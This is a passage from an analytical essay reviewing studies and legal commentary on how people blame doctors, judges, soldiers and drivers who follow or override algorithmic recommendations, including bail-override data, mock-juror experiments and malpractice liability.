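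Shaffer and Arkes later studied what patients objected to, working with Probst and other researchers. *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* (Shaffer, Probst et al., 2013) compared a doctor who diagnosed alone with one who used a computer aid and one who asked an expert colleague. Participants rated the unaided doctor significantly higher than the one who used the computer, but not significantly higher than the one who asked a colleague.

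This only partly fits the abdication explanation. If the doctor's fault is handing over a decision he should make himself, then relying on a colleague should count against him too, but patients seem to have objected to the machine in particular. In the drunk-driving study, by contrast, people blamed the judge about equally whether her adviser was an algorithm or a probation officer.

Shaffer and colleagues also found that patients' attitudes toward statistics did not predict how they felt about decision aids. Patients who believed their health depended mainly on their own actions felt more positive about unaided care and more negative about care with a computer aid.

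The dislike has persisted with newer software. In a January 2025 study reported by Medical Economics, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed 1,276 US adults mock advertisements for a family doctor. Some did not mention AI, and others said the doctor used it for diagnosis, treatment or administrative work. Mentioning any of these uses lowered ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy, and made people less willing to book an appointment. In a summary from the University of Würzburg, the researchers call the reductions in trustworthiness small but say these could add up as AI spreads through medicine. They suggest that doctors explain the benefits, such as more time for patients.

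The abdication explanation does not easily explain the result for the administrative version. People thought less of a doctor who used AI for paperwork, even though she had not handed over any medical judgement. At least some of what these studies measure must be a broader unease about AI in medicine.

In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026), 425 of 524 respondents (81.1%) were very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely too much on AI without critically questioning its results. The high figure is not surprising, because the question described deference in terms that few people would approve of. Still, it suggests that people would not be sympathetic to a doctor who defended a decision by saying the software recommended it.

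None of these patient studies shows that doctors who follow bad advice get as much blame as doctors who override good advice. Patients could also have a low opinion of a doctor's skill and still blame him less when something goes wrong, since they may give the computer some of both the credit and the blame, as Pezzo and Pezzo's participants seemed to do.

### The person at the controls

Another argument for this view comes from accidents with automated machines. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of such a machine to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology, even though she had only limited control over it.

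One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

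The operators had overridden an automatic safety system that was right, and they were blamed for it. A *Los Angeles Times* headline less than two weeks later attributed the accident primarily to human error. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wrote that it would have been a minor incident without human failures. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

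In the other case most relevant to deference, the operator's mistake was failing to intervene. A self-driving Uber car hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time. Video showed the driver looking down shortly before the crash. Press coverage soon focused on the driver, and the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against her.

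So people blamed one set of operators for intervening and another for failing to intervene. Elish's third case, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, shows that a person formally in control may have little real control. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up and stalled it. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

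These cases show that people can blame an operator for following a machine as well as for overriding it, but not that they blame both equally. Elish chose accidents that illustrate her idea, and nobody can measure how much blame the Three Mile Island operators would have received for leaving the pumps on in a different accident. Three Mile Island could also support the first view, since the public condemned operators who had interfered with a working system. Elish also says she is writing about how people perceive blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability.

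She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses to patients in six known accidents. When a technician entered certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered radiation but reported that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. The technicians followed a false reading, and the press blamed the computer.

Elish points to two differences. The technician could have known about the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. The accidents became public only after months of inquiries, by which time investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault.

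This suggests a limit to the view that people who defer are blamed just as much. A radiologist who accepts an algorithm's false all-clear has the scan in front of her, so anyone can ask why she did not see the bleed. A doctor who relies on a measurement she cannot check is closer to the Therac-25 technician, and people may be more willing to excuse her.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the idea of a moral crumple zone to current AI. It argues that a company can shift liability to users and contractors by keeping a "human in the loop", while disclaiming responsibility for harm its system later causes.

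Some recent experiments support part of this view. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told participants about a two-member team that made a mistake while processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was an employee, and the other was either a second employee or an AI system. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused the error. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

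In four experiments with about 300 to 600 people each, participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more when the partner was an AI than when it was a person. This held even when they imagined themselves as the human. In the first experiment, they put their own share at about 48 with an AI partner and 41 with a human partner.

The researchers think the effect occurs because people see an AI as less free to choose, and therefore see the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden it. In the second experiment, with 602 people, differences in perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. The effect was about as large for a filing error that made another team work some overtime as for falsified financial records.

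An employee who hopes to share the blame would therefore do better with a human partner than with an AI. But Nyilasy and colleagues did not compare working with an AI to working alone, or following its advice to overriding it. On their scale, participants could also give more responsibility to one team member only by giving less to the other. Participants in the drunk-driving study rated the judge and the algorithm separately, and they blamed both.

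Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, and two co-authors applied a similar argument to doctors in a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum* (summarised in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025). Hospitals expect doctors to use AI to reduce errors, but leave them responsible for deciding when to override it or defer to it. A doctor can err by following bad guidance or by not following good guidance, and she often cannot see how the system reached its recommendation. Myers and his colleagues call this "an immense, almost superhuman, burden". *Medical Economics* quotes one of them, Shefali Patil, as saying that AI is shifting liability onto physicians when it was supposed to ease their burden.

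They want hospitals and other health care organisations to take on more of the burden. These organisations could give doctors checklists for evaluating AI output, record what happens to patients when doctors use it, and share what they learn about when the software tends to be right. Doctors could also practise with AI in simulations.

Myers and his co-authors cite research in which people consistently considered physicians more liable for harm involving AI than health care organisations, AI vendors or regulators. Doctors and patients may agree on this. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), patients wanted a clearly identifiable human to make the decision, and physicians said they remained accountable even for systems they did not fully control.

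But a doctor can be the most liable party whatever she does and still have a reason to follow the algorithm's advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that people assign her 60% of the blame when she follows bad advice and 80% when she overrides good advice. She bears more blame than anyone else in both cases, but she is still better off following the advice. The *JAMA Health Forum* argument explains why doctors feel exposed whichever way they decide, but to show that they are equally exposed, researchers would have to compare the two choices directly, as Ozer and colleagues did for the judge.

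## The view that overriders deserve the extra blame

Experiments with jurors and the public can measure how much people blame a judge who overrode an algorithm, but not how much blame she deserves. On the third view, people are right to judge someone more harshly for overriding an algorithm that was right than for following one that was wrong. One argument is that the first person had been correctly warned, while the second had been misled.

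The rest of the argument for extra blame concerns the people who get hurt. Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a doctor working alone is right in 84, and they disagree on 16. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the aid must be right in 11 and the doctor in five. If she overrode the aid whenever they disagreed, she would correct five of its errors and add 11 of her own. A rule that makes her hesitate to override protects the patients in those 11 cases.

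Extra blame does this by raising the confidence she needs. Let F be the blame for wrongly following, O the blame for wrongly overriding, and p the chance, by her own estimate, that the advice is wrong. Her expected blame is p × F if she follows and (1 − p) × O if she overrides, so overriding is safer for her only when

p > O / (O + F)

If both errors bring equal blame, a doctor overrides whenever she thinks the advice is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings three units of blame and wrongly following the advice brings two, she has to be more than 60% sure that the advice is wrong. Assuming that both errors do equal harm, the higher threshold helps patients if doctors overrate their own judgement. But if a doctor who feels 55% sure is right 55% of the time, it prevents overrides that would have done good. The argument for extra blame therefore depends on how accurate real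 overrides are.

### How bail judges' overrides turned out

The most detailed evidence comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of 62 bail judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

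It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes. A judge might override the algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, not because she misjudged the risk. And when she detains someone, nobody learns how he would have behaved if released.

To account for differences in leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of her defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those people with the rate she would have had by releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would therefore have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, no matter how many she released.

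The second of those rates is partly unknown, because she detained some of the low scorers. To estimate it, the researchers relied on the court having assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so that every judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Among defendants below a given score, some judges released nearly everyone. For each judge, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the people released from that group against the share of the group released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's height there is an estimate of the misconduct rate if the whole group had been released. They repeated this for a range of scores.

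By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their disagreements with it raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random, though that figure is rough, with a standard error of 14 points. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone.

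The result depends heavily on the extended line. If the researchers had assumed nothing about the detained defendants, so that all or none of them might have committed misconduct, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. But other ways of drawing the line gave similar results. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possibility beyond that, the share was still at least 87%.

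Some other fields have similar results. Angelova and colleagues cite research finding that managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm made worse hires, and that most departures from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification. Berger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, cite a meta-analysis which found that, on average, people working with AI do not outperform the better of the two working alone. They think this conclusion is too pessimistic because the research has paid too little attention to how people learn.

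### The judges who did better

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues could not confidently identify every judge's skill, but they split the judges into a likely stronger and a likely weaker group. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar in the data. Experience, gender and political affiliation did not predict which judges were in the stronger group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

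The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm did not have. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's own inputs. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered was helping, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, which were weak predictors of risk, and more likely to release people whom court staff had flagged as a threat to others, which was a stronger predictor. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

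After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges also released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. Angelova and colleagues suggest that vivid recent events come to mind too easily, but fear of being the next judge to release someone who commits such a crime could also explain the drop.

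If fear contributes to these judges' errors, more blame could make their decisions worse. It would also deter mainly lenient overrides because these judges, like Surden's, are never blamed for wrongly detaining someone. Blame would therefore miss many of their errors, since the published override rates imply that slightly more than half of all overrides in this court detained someone whom the algorithm would have released.

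### A trial in which the algorithm did worse

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had different results. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in which judges chose between cash bail and release on a signature. In a random subset of cases, the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation. Seeing the recommendation did not make decisions measurably more accurate. Following it every time would have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, because more people who would have behaved well without cash bail would have had to pay it.

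In a 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the judge overrode the algorithm in 232 of the 948 cases where the judge saw its recommendation. In 162 of those 232 cases, the judge released someone on a signature when the algorithm had recommended cash bail. The researchers found no clear sign that seeing the advice helped the judge choose the right cases to override.

The two studies can both be right, because they tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranks defendants, not how strict it is. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the Wisconsin recommendations as issued, which were stricter than the judge's decisions. If an algorithm is too strict, a judge who ranks defendants no better than it does can still improve on it by releasing more of them. Since a judge has to accept or reject the recommendation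 as issued, the Wisconsin comparison is closer to her actual choice.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the wider research on AI and judges' decisions and find mixed results from comparisons between people and algorithms. One study they cite estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. This is consistent with the 90% figure but is a much weaker claim. They also report that judges override often, that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that there is little evidence on when overrides help.

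Their figures also show how fallible these aids are. Pretrial risk tools, most of which are simple points systems, score between 0.64 and 0.73 at separating people who go on to commit misconduct from those who do not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Angelova and colleagues tried a machine-learning algorithm instead, the share of judges who did worse rose from 90% to 95%, so the case for deferring should strengthen as aids improve. That case is much weaker for software like that in the multicentre study of brain scans, which raised far more false alarms than the radiologists did.

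### Moving judgement into the design

Santoro (2026) applies the argument against overrides to the battlefield. In *Designing Lethal Decisions*, written for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that last-minute human override is least reliable where the stakes are highest, because people there have little time, poor information and no chance to undo a mistake.

In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one that may carry explosives or a family. They can judge it by how it moves, when it appears and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, designers can in principle build them into a model. If the cues are not that systematic, he argues, the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and under stress. He answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for any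 model by arguing that a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive data will probably also be too strange for one person in a hurry.

Any system must also balance missed threats against civilian deaths. Santoro thinks commanders and lawmakers should set that balance in advance, through doctrine and the rules of engagement, and not leave it to each operator. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of targets, and step in if they saw any.

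Santoro offers no data, but one experimental finding supports him. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. DiNapoli (2026) does not draw Santoro's conclusion, and argues in *The End of the Loop* for meaningful human control of the US Defense Department's AI.

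The weak point in Santoro's argument is the assumption that the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". The stronger bail judges had more information than the algorithm. Designers could have added some of it to the algorithm, as Angelova and colleagues recommend, but until they do, judges have to use it themselves. A soldier who can see children getting into the van is in the same position if the system has no record of them.

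Santoro's argument also gives less support to extra blame than it first seems to. If operators cannot reliably correct the system under pressure, it is unfair to make them its main safeguard and then punish them for mistakes. He extends responsibility to the engineers who designed the system, the officials who bought it and the leaders who authorised its use.

### Overrides worth keeping

A particular override can be reasonable even if overriding lowers accuracy on average. The doctor in the opening example added more errors than she corrected because she overrode the aid every time she disagreed. If she could pick out the five cases in which she was right and override only those, she and the aid together would be right in 95 of 100 cases, more than either alone. Each override should be judged by whether she had a good reason to think it was one of the five.

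People can sometimes tell when an algorithm is wrong. In an earlier draft of the bail study, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) cite research on a child-maltreatment hotline where the software had miscalculated some risk scores. Call workers were more likely to override those scores than the correct ones.

Counting good and bad overrides can also hide their value if a few overrides produce most of the benefit. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a homelessness caseworker who can override the standard assignment only a limited number of times. She should use an override when the gain exceeds what she could expect from saving it for later. If most gains are small but a few are enormous, as when a place in housing averts a safety crisis, she should save her overrides for those rare cases. The model assumes that she can tell when an override would bring a gain, which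 the weaker bail judges apparently could not.

Angelova and colleagues checked whether their judges were preventing the most serious offences while allowing more minor ones. When they weighted misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. But they used the lowest available cost within each category, so a murder counted the same as an assault, which makes this a weak test of whether overrides prevent rare disasters.

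A penalty that frightened everyone out of overriding would prevent good overrides as well as bad ones. If radiologists didn't dare to contradict an all-clear, bleeds that they saw and the software missed would go untreated. People already find it hard to resist bad advice. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), wrong AI predictions tend to make experts perform worse. Designers would also lose a warning sign, because a run of overrides on similar cases can alert them to a fault in the software.

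In theory, blaming people only for failed overrides should deter skilled people less, because they fail less often, but this requires them to know that they are skilled. If the better judges are unsure of themselves and the worse ones are confident, the penalty will deter the better judges from overriding instead.

### Careless overrides and unlucky ones

Santoro points out that the armed forces distinguish between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. A soldier who fires on a van of civilians after honestly misreading ambiguous signs faces different consequences from one who acts recklessly. The same distinction applies to overrides. An override is careless if the person did not look properly at the evidence, ignored how reliable the aid usually is, or acted on something irrelevant, such as yesterday's unrelated crime. An override is unlucky if the person weighed the advice and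 had a sound reason to reject it, but still turned out wrong.

Suppose a doctor overrides an algorithm only when it has an 80% chance of being wrong, and she estimates that chance correctly. About one in five of her overrides will still turn out wrong, though each was a good decision. People who judge by outcomes will blame her for those overrides, but they won't blame a colleague who overrides on a whim and happens to be right.

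It is hard to say that a risk score "turned out to be right" about one defendant, because it indicates only that his risk was higher than most people's. The bail study's published averages imply that roughly 29% of the defendants released against a recommendation to detain missed court or were arrested, so most did neither. A judge may have known about a defendant's higher risk and still had good reason to release him, even if he then commits a crime and she seems in hindsight to have foolishly ignored a warning.

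Carelessness deserves blame whichever way the person decides. A radiologist who accepts an all-clear without reading the scan is as careless as one who dismisses an alert without reading it. The second radiologist may still deserve more blame, because an alert is a reason to look again and the first had no such warning. How strong a reason it is depends on how many of the software's alerts are false.

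The outcome of a single case cannot show whether an override was careless or unlucky. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge on average, and their estimates for individual judges were still too imprecise to identify reliably who was good at overriding. A jury or disciplinary panel usually has one case, so it has to look at what the person examined and what reason she gave before anyone knew the result, and ask whether that reason involved anything the algorithm had not already taken into account.

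## Why the studies of doctors and of judges disagree

In the radiology studies, mock jurors were much harder on a radiologist who overrode a correct alert than on one who followed a false all-clear. In the drunk-driving study, the public blamed a sentencing judge about equally whether she had overridden an algorithm or followed it. The difference in measures, verdicts in the radiology studies and a ten-point rating in the drunk-driving study, does not explain the disagreement. If jurors' leanings follow a bell curve, the gap between the two radiologists is about 0.6 standard deviations in the brain bleed case and about 0.45 in the cancer case. The drunk-driving results are consistent with an override penalty of at most about 0.05.

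Either the asymmetry depends on the kind of decision, or something in the stories creates it in one set of studies and hides it in the other. The likely candidates are what the advice shows about how careful the person was, whether people want a human to decide, whether the advice matches normal practice, and how the stories are worded.

### What a correct alert reveals

When software catches a bleed, jurors learn that the bleed was detectable, which is some evidence that a careful radiologist would have seen it. A risk score is much weaker evidence about a judge's care, because even a careful judge could not have known that the accident would happen. Participants also knew that the defendant was a repeat drunk driver, whether or not an algorithm had recommended prison.

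A made-up example shows how far an alert should move a juror. Suppose radiologists have missed 200 bleeds, 100 plain enough for a careful reader to see and 100 too faint. The software catches 90 of the plain ones and 45 of the faint ones. Before hearing about the software, a juror should put the chance that a missed bleed was plain at 50%. A correct alert raises that chance to 67% (90 in 135), while a false all-clear lowers it to 15% (10 in 65). With good software, a false all-clear should therefore reduce blame for the radiologist who followed it more than a correct alert should increase blame for one who overrode it, because the software misses fewer bleeds than it catches and a miss is stronger evidence about how visible the bleed was.

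The mock jurors showed the opposite pattern. A correct alert raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 points, and a false all-clear lowered it by about six. If verdicts shift in proportion to the chance that the bleed was easy to see, those figures imply that jurors expected the software to catch about a quarter of the bleeds that radiologists miss. That is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's suggestion that people think AI gets everything right. But the six-point figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so Bernstein's suggestion could still be right.

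Brown University reported an effect of the false omission rate that fits this explanation well. If software rarely misses a bleed, any bleed it does miss was probably faint.

The appendicitis study also fits this explanation. Its aid only added up symptoms that jurors had heard about anyway, and in the published version the aid made no difference to the verdict. In this respect the study looks more like the study of the judge than like the radiology studies. The chemotherapy study is harder to explain this way, because participants rated doctors lower for rejecting the AI's advice even though there was no abnormality to overlook.

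### Ignoring advice when nothing is hidden

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied a decision that did not involve detecting anything. They had 60 people choose whether to keep 100 points or to keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, to take one of the two options.

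Another 633 US adults then decided how much to punish each choice. They had 70 points and could spend up to 20, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker. The points were worth £4 per 100, and the researchers carried out one decision for a randomly chosen tenth of these participants.

On average, participants spent 5.41 points punishing someone who had kept everything without receiving advice. They spent 4.34 when the person had followed advice to keep everything, and 6.12 when the person had ignored advice to share. The last two figures differ by 1.78 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations. About 60% of that difference comes from participants punishing people less for following bad advice, and the rest from punishing them more for ignoring good advice.

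An asymmetry can therefore arise even if people infer nothing about what a careful person would have noticed. But participants could have inferred something about character, since someone who stays selfish after being urged to share seems more firmly selfish. Leib and colleagues predicted their result on similar grounds, arguing that people are more lenient when they can trace bad behaviour to outside pressure. This reasoning applies less well to a radiologist, who did not want to miss the bleed.

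Participants also judged every combination of advice and behaviour, which encourages direct comparison. Each juror in the radiology studies saw only one version, so the gap of 1.78 points may be larger than it would have been if each participant had judged only one combination.

### Decisions people want a human to make

Whether a scan shows a bleed is a question of fact, but a judge choosing a sentence has to balance public safety against the defendant's freedom. A judge who rejects a recommendation for prison may accept that the defendant is dangerous and still think prison too harsh. If people see that choice as her job, they have less reason to blame her for the override and more reason to object if she lets an algorithm choose. The complaints about abdication in the drunk-driving study fit this explanation.

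Some evidence does not support the idea that the studies disagree because people dislike machines making moral decisions. Whether to share money with a charity is also a moral choice, yet Leib and colleagues found that following selfish advice reduced punishment. They also cite work by Bigman and Gray showing that people dislike machines making moral decisions in both medicine and law, so that dislike does not explain why the results for doctors and judges differ.

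*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) describes experiments in which a person made a decision that appeared racially biased, in settings that included courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held that person less responsible when an AI had contributed to the decision. The conclusion covers all the settings together, so courts could be an exception, and the experiments concerned apparent bias rather than wrong predictions. Even so, the results weaken the claim that people never let a judge share responsibility with an algorithm.

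### A driver who takes the wheel

Cars offer a test outside medicine and law. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described cars with two drivers, one who drives and another who monitors and steps in if the first makes an error. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

When a machine drives and a human monitors, the human can make two kinds of mistake that kill a pedestrian. She can override the machine, steering the car off a safe course and into the pedestrian, or she can follow it, letting the car hit a pedestrian she could have avoided.

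Awad and colleagues tested whether people blame humans more than machines. They did not compare overriding with following, but their regression results allow a rough comparison. The ratings run from 0 to 100 and combine blame with how far the driver caused the death. In the first study, for example, the estimate for a human who wrongly intervened is 85.1, the sum of a baseline of 18.7, 2.1 for being human and 64.3 for making a mistake.

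| Study | Human wrongly overrode the machine | Human wrongly followed the machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 786 people | 85.1 | 75.6 | 9.5 |
| Second study, 382 people | 82.3 | 68.1 | 14.2 |
| Third study, 389 people, where someone dies whatever the drivers do | 37.8 | 41.4 | −3.6 |

The asymmetry in the first two studies has at least two possible causes besides the override itself. One is that people tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than inaction, and steering into someone is an action while letting the car continue is not. The radiology case lacks this difference because the radiologist reports a clear scan in both versions. The other possible cause is that the human who overrode the machine was the only one at fault, while the human who followed it made the same mistake as the machine.

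In the first study, the same calculation gives 82.9 for a machine that wrongly overrode the other driver, almost as much as for a human who did so. This means people were not reacting specifically to a human defying a machine.

In the third study, the drivers could hit either one pedestrian or five, and the asymmetry disappeared. Perhaps people judge an override most harshly when not overriding would have harmed nobody. That could help explain why doctors and judges are judged differently. Following a correct alert would have saved the stroke patient from injury with little downside, while following a recommendation for prison would have taken away a man's freedom. This is a guess, and the third study differed from the others in more than one way.

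These numbers come from people recruited online who read short hypothetical stories. In the first two studies, when both drivers had made a mistake, participants blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. When Awad and colleagues gave realistic newspaper articles to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, that difference shrank to 2.6 points. The extra blame for overriding might also shrink under these conditions, but this wasn't tested because the articles did not include wrong interventions.

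### Advice that matches normal practice

In the chemotherapy study, rejecting the AI's advice lowered a doctor's score by 1.90 points when the AI had recommended the standard dose, but by only 0.54 when it had recommended the unusual one. A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice.

*How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2021) discusses the worry that doctors will reject unusual advice, even when it is correct, because they could be held liable for departing from standard practice. The smaller figure suggests that potential jurors would not give doctors a reason to do so.

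Leib and colleagues found a similar pattern. Participants punished people about half a point more for sharing their money after reading advice to keep it than for sharing it after reading advice to share. Nobody had lost anything because the advice was ignored, so participants seem to have punished people slightly just for ignoring it. This extra punishment was more than three times as large when people ignored advice to share and kept the money.

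Normal practice is a less convincing explanation for the difference between doctors and judges. The radiologist reported a clear scan whether she had followed the software or overridden it, and the judge chose probation in both versions, so each decision was equally unusual in both versions. The explanation would work only if participants thought that following software was normal for radiologists but not for judges. Actual practice gives little support for that belief, since radiologists routinely dismiss false alarms. Participants may have held it anyway, but the published results do not establish what they thought was usual.

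### What the stories say about accuracy and effort

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors who knew the AI's error rates were less harsh on radiologists who had disagreed with it. Overestimating AI may therefore increase the penalty for overriding it, but people can impose a penalty without overestimating it. Leib and colleagues told participants that the AI worked by predicting the next word, much like predictive text on a phone, and participants still punished people for ignoring it.

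The effort described in a story can matter even more. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a second reading of the scan lowered the share siding with the patient by about 22 percentage points, nearly as much as the gap between overriding and following the algorithm in the earlier brain bleed study. The alert and the bleed were the same in both versions, so visibility cannot explain the drop.

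AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. But the radiologist had rejected the machine's finding, so it is odd to call this deference. A simpler explanation is that jurors suspected she had not looked carefully enough.

The best-supported of the four explanations is therefore that people infer how much care was taken, though it needs a slight revision. Jurors seem to consider whether the person took the warning seriously, as well as whether the bleed was visible. The finding about the judge might therefore change if the story said she had barely glanced at the file.

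### A colleague's second opinion

If people reacted differently to machines than to other people, replacing the software with a human adviser should change the asymmetry. Leib and colleagues tested this and found that, among people who kept all the money, the gap between ignoring and following advice was 1.86 points when the adviser was a person and 1.70 when it was an AI. The experiment was large enough to have a 91% chance of detecting a one-point difference between the two sources.

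The drunk-driving study found no asymmetry, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a probation officer. In the experiments that the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes, input from an AI lowered a biased decision-maker's responsibility about as much as input from a human adviser. The source of the advice therefore seems to make little difference, whether or not a setting produces an asymmetry, so attitudes to machines are unlikely to explain why the studies of doctors and judges disagree.

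Some evidence suggests that people divide responsibility differently with an AI than with a human. When someone followed selfish advice, Leib and colleagues' participants gave a human adviser about 38% of the responsibility and an AI about 36%. Nyilasy and colleagues found a larger difference in their loan-processing teams. But both studies had participants divide a fixed total between the two parties, and the small difference in Leib and colleagues' study did not extend to punishment.

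Patients may be less even-handed, since those Shaffer and colleagues studied objected to computer aids in particular. But they were less likely to hold a doctor who had used one responsible for a bad outcome, according to AuntMinnie's *Patients may react negatively to CDS systems*.

No published study appears to have tested how jurors judge a radiologist who misses the bleed after a colleague, rather than software, correctly identifies it. If jurors punish radiologists because a correct alert suggests the bleed was visible, the penalty should be larger for dismissing a colleague. A colleague who saw the bleed shows that a human eye could see it, whereas software might have picked up a pattern that no person would notice. If jurors instead punish radiologists because they think AI is infallible, the penalty should be smaller with a colleague.

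### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Several studies published in 2026 come close to a direct test, but none appears to have compared overriding with following while holding harm, detectability and the aid's known accuracy equal. The second-reading experiment had no radiologist who followed the AI, the replication of the chemotherapy study had no doctor who worked without AI, and the loan-processing teams had no recommendation to accept or reject.

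Such an experiment could present both the radiologist and the judge in three situations: working with no aid, following wrong advice, and overriding correct advice. Every story would describe the same amount of effort and end in an equally serious injury. To make the bleed and the man's dangerousness equally detectable, experimenters could tell participants that five of ten experienced radiologists had seen the bleed when they read the scan without software, or that five of ten experienced judges had thought the man too dangerous to release. Detecting a ten-point difference between the radiologist's gap and the judge's would take roughly 750 people for each of the six versions, or about 4,500 in all.

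Suppose participants learn that the aid is right 80% of the time, whichever answer it gives. Other things being equal, overriding it is then a worse bet than following it, so some extra blame for the override would be reasonable even though both decisions turned out wrong. The two bets are equally good only if the aid is right half the time, so the experiment should include a version with that accuracy. If people still blamed the override more in that version, they would be penalising defiance itself. If the gap appeared only as the aid became more accurate, they would be responding to how good a bet each person had made.

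## What courts do with a rejected recommendation

Mock jurors only have to say which side they favour, but a real patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the doctor owed him a duty of care, that she breached it by falling below the standard of care, that the breach caused his injury, and that he suffered harm. The doctor's duty to her own patient and the harm he suffered are usually undisputed, so most arguments are about breach and causation. A rejected recommendation can be evidence on both.

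### An alert is evidence, not an order

Malpractice law has no general rule that doctors must follow software recommendations. In the stroke case, the alert would be evidence of where a competent radiologist should have looked, and the jury would decide whether such a radiologist might still have dismissed it on this scan.

According to Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, a patient has to show that the doctor's decision to follow or depart from the software's output was unreasonable. They think this is difficult because a model can work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, and the doctor may not have known that its output was unreliable for this patient. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, adds that nobody may be able to see how the model reached its answer. She advises hospitals to record the output and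 the reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

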